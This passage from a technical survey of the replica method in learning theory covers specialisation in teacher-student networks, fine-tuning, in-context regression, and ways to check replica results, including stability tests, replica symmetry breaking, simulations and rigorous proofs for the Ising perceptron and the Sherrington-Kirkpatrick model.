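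Whether the transition exists depends on the activation function. With a quadratic activation and Gaussian weights, it never occurs because there are no higher-degree terms to learn. If the activation is odd, it has no quadratic part, and the error stays constant until the transition.

Monte Carlo sampling of the posterior with $D=150$ agrees closely with the predicted errors in both phases, and simulations with $D=200$ confirm the power law for the higher overlaps. However, most runs had to start from the teacher's weights to reach the specialised phase. These runs confirm that specialised students exist, but do not show that training finds them. When started from random weights, the samplers with binary weights got stuck, and those with Gaussian weights either stayed in the universal phase or needed a time that appeared to grow exponentially with $D$. A fast message-passing algorithm achieves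 the error of the universal phase at every amount of data, but its construction prevents it from specialising. The simulations do not settle whether specialisation is hard to reach when the output weights vary continuously.

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) extends the analysis to networks with several trained layers whose widths are proportional to the input dimension. Specialisation then happens in steps, starting in the layers closest to the input and then spreading deeper. Within a layer, some units specialise before others. Here too, training algorithms tend to reach worse solutions that the theory also describes.

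### Fine-tuning a pretrained student

Networks often train in stages, first on a large general data set and then on a small specific one. The linear model already covers the simplest version. Suppose pretraining has produced weights $w_0$, and fine-tuning on new data uses the penalty $\tfrac12|w-w_0|^2$ in place of $\tfrac12|w|^2$. Measuring all weights from $w_0$ restores the original problem, except that the teacher is now at squared distance $d_0=|w^\ast-w_0|^2/N$ instead of 1. Hence

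$$E_g=\frac{\kappa^2d_0+\sigma^2\alpha}{(\kappa+\alpha)^2-\alpha},$$

and the best ridge parameter is $\sigma^2/d_0$. The better the starting point, the more strongly one should hold on to it.

The distance $d_0$ follows from a replica calculation for pretraining. Let the pretraining teacher have overlap $\rho$ with the new one, let $E_0$ be the student's error on the pretraining task, and let $s=\alpha_0/(\alpha_0+\kappa_0)$ be the factor by which pretraining shrinks the teacher's weights on average. Then

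$$d_0=E_0+2(1-\rho)\,s .$$

For $\alpha_0=10$, $\rho=0.9$, noise of variance 0.1 in both stages and the best $\lambda$ for pretraining, this gives $d_0=0.21$. Fine-tuning with one example for every two weights reduces the error to 0.15, while a student that starts from zero reaches 0.57 with the same data. When pretraining uses its best $\lambda$, $E_0=1-s$ and $d_0$ is below 1 only for $\rho>\tfrac12$. For less similar teachers, starting from $w_0$ is worse than starting from zero. Multiplying $w_0$ by $\rho$ before fine-tuning avoids this, because the distance is then $1-\rho^2s$.

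For a nonlinear student, the second energy depends on the whole vector $w_0$, so the calculation needs two sets of replicas, like the tree-committee calculation in the second section. One replica from the pretraining set supplies $w_0$.

### In-context regression

A language model can also pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. In a linear version of this, each training sequence contains $\alpha_cN$ labelled examples from its own random teacher, followed by a new input $x$. A simplified attention layer, the component with which such models combine information across a prompt, predicts

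$$x^{\mathsf T}\Gamma v,\qquad v=\sum_i y^ix^i ,$$

where the sum runs over the examples in the prompt. Pretraining fits the $N\times N$ matrix $\Gamma$ to $P$ sequences.

If the teachers come from a fixed pool $w_1,\dots,w_k$, the average over the training data has three nested levels:

$$\mathbb E[Z^n]=\int\prod_ad\Gamma^a\,e^{-\frac\beta2\sum_a|\Gamma^a|^2}\;\mathbb E_{\rm pool}\left(\frac1k\sum_{t=1}^k\mathbb E_{{\rm sequence}\,|\,w_t}\prod_ae^{-\beta\ell(\Gamma^a)}\right)^{P},$$

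where $\ell(\Gamma)$ is the energy of one sequence. The innermost average is over the inputs and label noise in a sequence, the next over the choice of teacher for that sequence, and the outermost over the pool. All replicas share all three. Moving the average over the pool inside the bracket would give every sequence a fresh teacher, and the result would describe a model that had seen unlimited tasks.

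With unlimited tasks and sequences, symmetry makes the best $\Gamma$ a multiple of the identity, and the error on a new task is

$$\frac{1+\sigma^2}{\alpha_c+1+\sigma^2}.$$

With two examples per weight and $\sigma^2=0.1$, this is 0.35, while ridge regression on the same prompt reaches 0.084. The layer can only rescale $v$, whereas ridge regression also corrects for the correlations among the inputs. During pretraining, the part of the label that no $\Gamma$ can reproduce acts as noise in the Gaussian approximation, just as it does for kernels. Since $\Gamma$ has $N^2$ entries, a weakly penalised layer should have an error peak near $P=N^2$ sequences, even if every label in the prompts is correct.

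## Checking a replica result

A few lines of arithmetic usually reveal an algebra mistake in a replica calculation. A wrong assumption about the overlaps is harder to catch, because the result can still be correct in every simple limit and give a smooth, plausible learning curve. It therefore makes sense to do the quick checks first and test the assumption separately.

### The value at n = 0 and the simple limits

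Any positive number to the power zero is 1, so $\mathbb E[Z^n]=1$ at $n=0$ and the exponent must vanish there. If the exponent contains a term without a factor $n$, dividing by $n$ makes the free energy diverge as $n\to0$. For example, omitting the factor $1/\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$ from the density of the label noise leaves such a term. At $n=0$, the bracket for one example is then $\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$ instead of 1, which adds $\tfrac\alpha2\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$ to the exponent per weight. This check does not detect mistakes proportional to $n$, because they also vanish at $n=0$.

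The next step is to look at extreme settings. The linear student must have $E_g=1$ without data and $E_g\to0$ with unlimited data. Without noise and as $\lambda\to0$, its error must vanish for $\alpha>1$. These limits are weaker than they look. If we get one sign in the denominator of the error formula wrong and write

$$E_g=\frac{\kappa^2+\sigma^2\alpha}{(\kappa+\alpha)^2+\alpha},$$

the result still has all of them. The very first training examples reveal the mistake. A student with a single example has weights $\hat w=yx/(1+\lambda)$, and a few random inputs in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their effects add up. The error must therefore start as

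$$E_g\approx1+\alpha\left[\frac{1+\sigma^2}{(1+\lambda)^2}-\frac{2}{1+\lambda}\right].$$

With clean labels and $\lambda\to0$, the slope is $-1$ because each example fixes one of $N$ directions. The correct formula gives this slope, and the one with the wrong sign gives $-3$.

A solved special case tests more than a limit does. For ridge regression, random matrix theory supplies one. For a perceptron with weights $\pm1$, Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026) use a neat one in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron* ("Ising" means that the weights are $\pm1$). Let each example multiply the probability of a student by some function $U(w\cdot x)$. The replica-symmetric result is the stationary value over $q$ and $\hat q$ of

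$$\mathbb E_z\log2\cosh(\sqrt{\hat q}\,z)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_z\log\mathbb E_v\,U\big(\sqrt q\,z+\sqrt{1-q}\,v\big)-\tfrac12\hat q(1-q).$$

For $U(s)=e^{hs}$, the weights do not interact. Each is subject to a random field of variance $\alpha h^2$, and the exact free energy follows from a single sum over $\pm1$. In the replica formula, the last two terms become $\tfrac12(\alpha h^2-\hat q)(1-q)$. Stationarity in $q$ gives $\hat q=\alpha h^2$, which matches the exact variance. Omitting the factor ½ in the last term would give half the correct variance.

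### Negative entropy

Once $\log Z$ is known, the entropy follows from $S=\log Z+\beta\langle H\rangle$, which Scardecchia derives for any Gibbs distribution. If the weights are discrete, $e^S$ is the effective number of students, so $S$ cannot be negative. If the weights are continuous, a negative entropy does not indicate an error. For example, the linear student's Gaussian distribution shrinks to a point as $\beta\to\infty$, so its entropy falls without limit.

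The most famous failure is the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass, which has $N$ variables equal to $\pm1$ and a random interaction between every pair. Its replica-symmetric free energy without an external field is

$$\log2+\mathbb E_z\log\cosh(\beta\sqrt q\,z)+\tfrac14\beta^2(1-q)^2,\qquad q=\mathbb E_z\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z).$$

At low temperature $1-q\approx\sqrt{2/\pi}/\beta$, and the entropy per variable tends to $-\tfrac14\beta^2(1-q)^2=-1/(2\pi)\approx-0.16$. This corresponds to $e^{-0.16N}$ configurations, far fewer than one, which is impossible. Kusuoka and Nakajima (2026), in *A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, write that this contradiction soon convinced physicists that replica symmetry could not hold at every temperature.

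### The binary perceptron with random labels

Negative entropy also occurs in a neural network, the perceptron with weights $\pm1$, when a coin flip decides every label. This is the extreme case of label noise, $p=\tfrac12$, where the labels are independent of the teacher. The storage capacity is the largest number of labels per weight that some student can reproduce without error.

A counting argument shows that the capacity is at most 1. Each of the $2^N$ students fits all $P$ labels with probability $2^{-P}$, so the expected number of error-free students is $2^{N-P}$, which quickly approaches zero as $N$ grows if $\alpha>1$.

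The replica-symmetric calculation breaks this limit. Setting $U(s)=1$ for $s>0$ and 0 otherwise, with the label absorbed into the input, gives two conditions:

$$q=\mathbb E_z\tanh^2(\sqrt{\hat q}\,z),\qquad \hat q=\frac{\alpha}{2\pi(1-q)}\;\mathbb E_z\frac{e^{-t^2}}{\Phi(t)^2},\qquad t=z\sqrt{\frac q{1-q}}.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the overlap $q$ between two error-free students rises, and the natural guess is that the capacity is the value of $\alpha$ at which $q$ reaches 1. Near that point, the first condition becomes $(1-q)^2\hat q\approx2/\pi$ and the second becomes $(1-q)^2\hat q\approx\alpha/2$, which together give $\alpha=4/\pi\approx1.27$. *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025) confirms this algebra by proving that the two conditions have exactly one solution below this value and none above it.

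The entropy shows where the result stops making sense. Solving the conditions numerically gives these values per weight:

| $\alpha$ | $q$ | Replica-symmetric entropy | Log of the expected number of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 0.833 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 1.27 | 1 | $-\infty$ | −0.19 |

Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard proposed in 1989 that the capacity is the point where the entropy reaches zero, about 0.833 labels per weight.

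### The stability test of de Almeida and Thouless

Many calculations involve continuous weights and need another test. In 1978 de Almeida and Thouless asked whether the replica-symmetric saddle point survives a small change that treats some pairs of replicas differently from others. Write $Q_{ab}=q+\epsilon_{ab}$ off the diagonal, with every row of $\epsilon$ summing to zero, and expand the exponent to second order in $\epsilon$. If the coefficient of $\sum\epsilon_{ab}^2$ has the wrong sign, replica symmetry fails. For the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model in an external field $h$, the solution is stable if

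$$\beta^2\,\mathbb E_z\operatorname{sech}^4(h+\beta\sqrt q\,z)<1 .$$

Without a field, it is unstable for every $\beta>1$. For $h>0$ inside the stable region, Kusuoka and Nakajima prove that the overlap of two replicas differs from $q$ by a Gaussian amount of order $1/\sqrt N$, whose variance diverges as the left-hand side approaches 1.

For a student with the penalty $\tfrac12|w|^2$ and any loss, trained at zero temperature, the same test reads

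$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(1-u'(s))^2\big]<1 .$$

Here $s$ is the student's output on an example before training on it, and $u(s)$ is the output after training, as given by the proximal step. In ridge regression the left-hand side equals $\alpha/(\kappa+\alpha)^2$, which is the number $\gamma$ that set the speed of the iteration and is below 1 for every $\lambda>0$. Convex losses always pass because $u'$ lies between 0 and 1, so $(1-u')^2\le 1-u'$, and the stationarity condition for $q$ gives $\alpha\,\mathbb E[1-u']=1-\delta<1$.

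Passing the test does not prove replica symmetry, because the test only covers small changes. For the binary perceptron at $\alpha=0.833$, the corresponding quantity is about 0.54, so the solution is comfortably stable just as its entropy turns negative. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, however, the test is exact. Lopatto (2026) proves in *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida-Thouless line in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* that the replica-symmetric formula holds wherever the condition does, a question that had been open for decades. Lopatto also points to explicit counterexamples to the generalised criterion in related models, where the variables interact in larger groups.

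### One step of replica symmetry breaking

If a test fails, the next simplest assumption is that the $n$ replicas fall into groups of size $m$. Two replicas have overlap $q_1$ if they are in the same group and a smaller overlap $q_0$ otherwise. Each replica shares its group with $m-1$ of the $n-1$ others, a fraction that tends to $1-m$ as $n\to0$. In this limit $m$ lies between 0 and 1, and $1-m$ is the probability that two students drawn from the Gibbs distribution belong to the same group. The saddle point must also be stationary in $m$.

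For the binary perceptron the solution has $q_1=1$, so every group consists of copies of a single student. Physicists call this a frozen phase. It makes the one-step calculation easy. The $m$ identical replicas in a group act like one student whose energy counts $m$ times, so the free energy follows from the replica-symmetric one at a different temperature:

$$\phi(\beta)=\frac1m\,\phi_{\rm RS}(m\beta),\qquad \phi=\frac1N\,\mathbb E\log Z .$$

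Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives $m\beta=\beta_c$, where $\beta_c$ is the inverse temperature at which the replica-symmetric entropy vanishes. Cooling beyond $\beta_c$ changes only $m$, and the number of training errors stays the same. Below $\alpha=0.833$, the entropy stays positive down to zero temperature, and some students make no errors. Above it, the entropy reaches zero at a finite $\beta_c$, and the errors remaining there are the fewest any student can make. This is why the zero of the replica-symmetric entropy gives the correct capacity, even though replica symmetry fails immediately beyond it.

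Gong and Li (2026) prove the frozen picture for every $\alpha>0$ in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*. With high probability, all but a fraction $e^{-c\sqrt N}$ of the error-free students have no other error-free student within $\delta N$ weight changes, where $c$ and $\delta$ are positive constants. Even flipping a single weight almost always causes an error, because about $\sqrt N$ of the training examples lie so close to a student's class boundary that the flip has a fair chance of misclassifying each of them. The probability that they all stay correctly classified is of order $e^{-c\sqrt N}$.

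One step of replica symmetry breaking is not always enough. In *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, Lopatto (2026) proves that without a field, the possible overlaps fill an interval from 0 to a maximum for every $\beta>1$. No finite number of steps can reproduce this interval exactly. In practice, the first step brings most of the improvement. The lowest energy per variable in this model is $-0.763$, compared with $-0.798$ from replica symmetry and $-0.765$ from one step.

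### Noisy labels and non-convex losses

Label noise combined with a non-convex loss is the most likely cause of broken replica symmetry in a teacher-student model. When a student cannot fit every label, a convex loss still has one best compromise, but under a non-convex loss, leaving different sets of labels unfitted can lead to distant groups of students with almost equal energies.

In the stability test, a smooth loss gives $u'=1/(1+\delta\,\ell''(u))$, which exceeds 1 where the loss curves downwards and grows without limit as $\ell''$ approaches $-1/\delta$. For a loss that counts errors, the jump in $u(s)$ makes the left-hand side of the test infinite. Replica symmetry therefore fails whenever even the student with the fewest training errors makes some, as in the earlier example with 10% flipped labels.

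Replica symmetry holds at the Bayes-optimal temperature, however non-convex the energy is. It can also hold at zero temperature with a non-convex loss, if the loss curves downwards only weakly or on few examples. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025) proves the replica-symmetric formula for such cases, provided they pass the stability test. Its applications include robust losses, which limit the influence of badly wrong labels, and negative penalties on the weights.

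### Simulations

A simulation tests both the algebra and the assumptions if it is accurate enough to distinguish a correct formula from a wrong one. Least squares without a penalty illustrates the accuracy needed, because its average error is known at every size. With $N$ weights, two examples per weight and $\sigma^2=0.1$, the average error is $0.1\,N/(N-1)$. This gives 0.1020 for 50 weights and 0.1010 for 100, while the prediction for infinite size is 0.1. The deviation roughly halves when $N$ doubles, so subtracting the first value from twice the second removes most of it and gives 0.1000. If a deviation does not shrink as $N$ grows, the theory is wrong or describes something other than what was simulated.

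The error also varies from one training set to the next, with a standard deviation of about

$$\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{(\alpha-1)^3N}},$$

which is $0.2/\sqrt N$ here. For 100 weights this is a fifth of the error itself. To resolve the 1% finite-size deviation at that size with a standard error a third as large, one needs about 3,600 training sets. With 800 weights and 15 training sets, the numbers in the linear experiments of Canatar and colleagues, the standard error would be about 2%. Loureiro and colleagues averaged ten runs for their curves on handwritten digits. Experiments of this size can confirm the shape of a learning curve but would miss an error of 1% in a constant.

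Using larger students usually helps more than using more training sets, because it reduces both the systematic deviation and the scatter. Both shrink more slowly near a transition. At the critical point of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, for example, the fluctuations of the overlap shrink only as $N^{-1/3}$, so going from 100 to 800 variables halves them, whereas $N^{-1/2}$ scaling would reduce them by a factor of 2.8. At $\alpha=1$ with no penalty, the average error is infinite, so the median is better to report.

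Overlaps are worth measuring as well as errors, because replica symmetry breaking may not show up in the test error alone. One can use separate runs of a sampling algorithm to draw two students from the Gibbs distribution of the same training set, then record the overlap of their weights. Under replica symmetry, the overlaps of such pairs cluster around $q$ with a spread of order $1/\sqrt N$. If the spread persists as $N$ grows, or the distribution has a second peak, replica symmetry is broken.

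### When an algorithm misses the predicted student

A simulation can disagree with a correct replica calculation, because the calculation describes typical students at a given energy and an algorithm may never find one. If simulations of large students reach a lower energy than the predicted minimum, the calculation is wrong, because no algorithm can go below the true minimum. If they only reach a higher energy, the algorithm may be stuck, or broken replica symmetry may have made the prediction too low, as it does in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model.

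Starting a second run from the teacher's weights can distinguish the two cases. If that run settles at the predicted error while runs from random weights settle elsewhere, the predicted student exists but the algorithm fails to reach it from there. The narrow one-hidden-layer networks described earlier behaved this way. The error of the stuck runs often matches another solution of the equations that gave the prediction.

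In the binary perceptron, an algorithm that succeeds in finding an error-free student ends in a dense region of solutions, while typical error-free students are isolated. Gong and Li show that students with exponentially many others nearby make up an exponentially small fraction of all solutions. Measuring the overlaps or robustness of the students an algorithm finds therefore does not test the replica prediction for typical ones.

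Changing the loss can prevent freezing, which Malatesta and colleagues trace to the jump in the Gibbs weight at the class boundary. They study a penalty $(-s)^\gamma$ for an example a distance $-s$ on the wrong side of the boundary. At positive temperature, they expect freezing for $\gamma<\tfrac12$, which includes counting errors ($\gamma=0$), but not for $\gamma>\tfrac12$. Even with $\gamma>\tfrac12$, freezing still occurs at zero temperature, and other kinds of replica symmetry breaking remain possible.

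### Do whole numbers determine the limit?

The replica method calculates $\mathbb E[Z^n]$ for $n=1,2,3,\dots$ and then uses the resulting formula near $n=0$. The mathematical objection is that a function's values at whole numbers don't determine the function. For example, adding $\sin(\pi n)$ to the formula changes none of these values but changes the slope at $n=0$ by $\pi$.

Carlson's theorem excludes such additions if the functions grow slowly enough. It states that two functions are equal if they are analytic for all complex $n$ with positive real part, grow more slowly there than $\sin(\pi n)$, and agree at every whole number. The linear student meets the growth condition. Its energy is at least $\tfrac12|w|^2$, so $Z$ is at most $(2\pi/\beta)^{N/2}$, and dividing $Z$ by this bound keeps the absolute value of $\mathbb E[Z^n]$ at most 1. A student with weights $\pm1$ and nonnegative energy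 also meets the condition, because $Z\le2^N$. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model does not meet it, because its interactions have no upper limit.

When $Z$ is unbounded, its whole-number moments may not determine the mean of $\log Z$. For example, if $\log Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, multiplying its density by $1+\tfrac12\sin(2\pi\log Z)$ leaves every whole-number moment of $Z$ unchanged but shifts the mean of $\log Z$ by about $10^{-8}$.

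Even where Carlson's theorem applies, it does not justify the method, because a replica calculation gives only the leading exponent of $\mathbb E[Z^n]$ for large $N$, and that exponent can change form between $n=1$ and $n=0$. Suppose that $Z=e^N$ for a fraction $e^{-N/2}$ of training sets and $Z=1$ for the rest. For every whole number $n\ge1$ the rare training sets dominate, and the exponent per weight is $n-\tfrac12$. For $n<\tfrac12$ the typical ones dominate, and the exponent is zero. Continuing the formula $n-\tfrac12$ to $n=0$ therefore describes the rare training sets instead of the typical ones. The first simple check exposes the mistake in this example, since the formula gives $-\tfrac12$ at $n=0$ instead of 0. In a real model both forms may vanish at $n=0$, and the check would then miss the mistake.

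The calculation also exchanges the limits $n\to0$ and $N\to\infty$ without proof. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026), which uses the replica method, treats such exchanges as a smaller problem than extrapolating from whole-number values of $n$. Neither problem has a general solution, so the case for the method rests on results that other arguments have confirmed.

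### Proofs by other routes

Interpolation is the most direct of these arguments. To treat the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, weaken the interactions by a factor $\sqrt s$ and give each variable an independent random field of variance $\beta^2q(1-s)$ to make up for the loss. At $s=0$ the variables are independent and the free energy is elementary. At $s=1$ we have the original model. Following the free energy from one end to the other gives

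$$\phi_{\rm RS}-\phi_N=\frac{\beta^2}4\int_0^1\mathbb E\big\langle(R_{12}-q)^2\big\rangle_s\,ds ,$$

where $\phi_N=\frac1N\mathbb E\log Z$ at finite size and $R_{12}$ is the overlap of two configurations drawn from the Gibbs distribution at stage $s$. The number of replicas here is two, and nothing has to go to zero. The identity shows that the replica-symmetric value is always an upper bound, and that its error is the spread of the overlap. Kusuoka and Nakajima show that the error is of order $1/N$ throughout the interior of the stable region for $h>0$, and they have checked their main theorems in the proof language Lean.

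Giorgio Parisi used replicas to find a formula that gives the free energy of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model as a minimum over all probability distributions of the overlap. A distribution concentrated at one point corresponds to replica symmetry, and one concentrated at two points corresponds to a single step of replica symmetry breaking. Francesco Guerra extended the interpolation to broken replica symmetry, and Michel Talagrand proved the matching bound. Together, their results established the Parisi formula. Lopatto's two theorems come from analysing the minimum in this formula, and Lopatto used language models to suggest arguments for the second.

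The cavity method compares a system with one that has one more weight or one more example. Franchini and colleagues apply it to the binary perceptron and obtain the replica formula for any number of steps of replica symmetry breaking. A new weight contributes the term with $2\cosh$, a new example contributes the term with $U$, and a correction removes the double counting. Their formula agrees with one that OpenAI published in September 2026. Franchini and colleagues report that OpenAI's theorems establish this formula as the limiting free energy for a class of functions $U$. For small $\alpha$, Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues had already proved the replica-symmetric version in *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities*, extending work by Talagrand.

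In teacher-student models, convexity and Bayes-optimality each make it possible to prove a replica result. For convex losses, Loureiro and colleagues write training as a minimum over weights and a maximum over auxiliary variables. A Gaussian comparison inequality replaces the random matrix of inputs with two random vectors, which leaves a problem with a few unknowns. Its solution satisfies the replica equations. For Bayes-optimal students, *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* gives a proof by interpolation. The 2025 proof for non-convex losses combines Gaussian comparison with a message-passing algorithm. The comparison gives only a bound, and the algorithm shows that some student attains it.

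The capacity of the binary perceptron took longest to confirm. The expected number of error-free students is exponentially larger than the typical number, so the average count cannot be used directly. Ding and Sun, in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, instead fix an approximation to the average of all solutions and then count. They showed that students can store at least 0.833 labels per weight, provided that a certain function of one variable never has the wrong sign. The best upper bound was 0.847, according to Gong and Li, until Brice Huang proved a matching one in *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron* (2024), subject to a similar condition on a function of two variables. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) verified both conditions by computer, using arithmetic that tracks every rounding error, and placed the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.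 The result also covers many non-Gaussian inputs, including inputs of $\pm1$.

### Formulas that still lack a proof

The perceptron theorems are narrower than the replica results they confirm. The capacity proof covers students that only have to get the sign of each label right. If every output must exceed a positive margin, Huang's bound depends on numerical conditions that change with the margin, most of which Huang verified only for a margin of zero. The cavity derivation of Franchini and colleagues assumes that $U$ is a positive mixture of exponentials, and therefore smooth and convex, so it doesn't cover a $U$ that counts errors at a finite temperature.

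The formulas for noisy teacher-student models with broken replica symmetry remain conjectures. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization* states them for labels that depend on noise and on a few projections of the input, and supports them with a replica calculation. So if someone minimises a non-convex loss on noisy labels and the stability test fails, they have no theorem to confirm the replica result.

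There is no proof of the overlap gap thresholds that Malatesta and colleagues calculated for the binary perceptron with a teacher. Barbier and colleagues studied networks whose hidden layer is about as wide as the input, and their results for the region where hidden units specialise are also unproven.
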